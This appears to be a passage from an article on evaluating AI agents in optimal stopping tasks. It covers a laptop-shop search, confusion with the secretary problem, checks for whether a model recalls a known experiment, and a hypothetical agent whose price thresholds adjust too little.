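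The agent may also confuse the laptop shop with the well-known secretary problem, in which the searcher can't go back and wants only the single best option. The best strategy there is to pass over roughly the first 37 percent of options and then take the next one that beats them all. An agent following that strategy in the laptop shop would refuse everything on the first seven of twenty pages, even a 99. A researcher would easily see this in the log, but one looking only at average search length would just see an agent that searches too long.

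Bin Tareaf checked whether the model was recalling a known experiment in several ways that also work for stopping tests. One was to ask the model, outside the game, to name the experiment from its instructions. Others were to keep the payoffs but change the cover story, and to change the payoffs so that reproducing the famous result was no longer profitable. In the laptop experiment, the file search can serve as the new cover story, and the stretched shop already changes the right answer.

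Suppose the invented agent calls the task an optimal stopping problem when asked in a copy of the run, but sets nearly the same thresholds in the file search, 84 at the lowest price and 72 at the highest. Recognizing the problem evidently didn't lead it to the right formula, which would have given 90 and 60. The agent adjusted its threshold whenever costs or possible gains changed, so it doesn't simply stop at the first acceptable option, but it adjusted too little to be cost-optimal. Its threshold starts near 80 and moves a little less than halfway to the optimal value, unless someone tells it what another page is worth.
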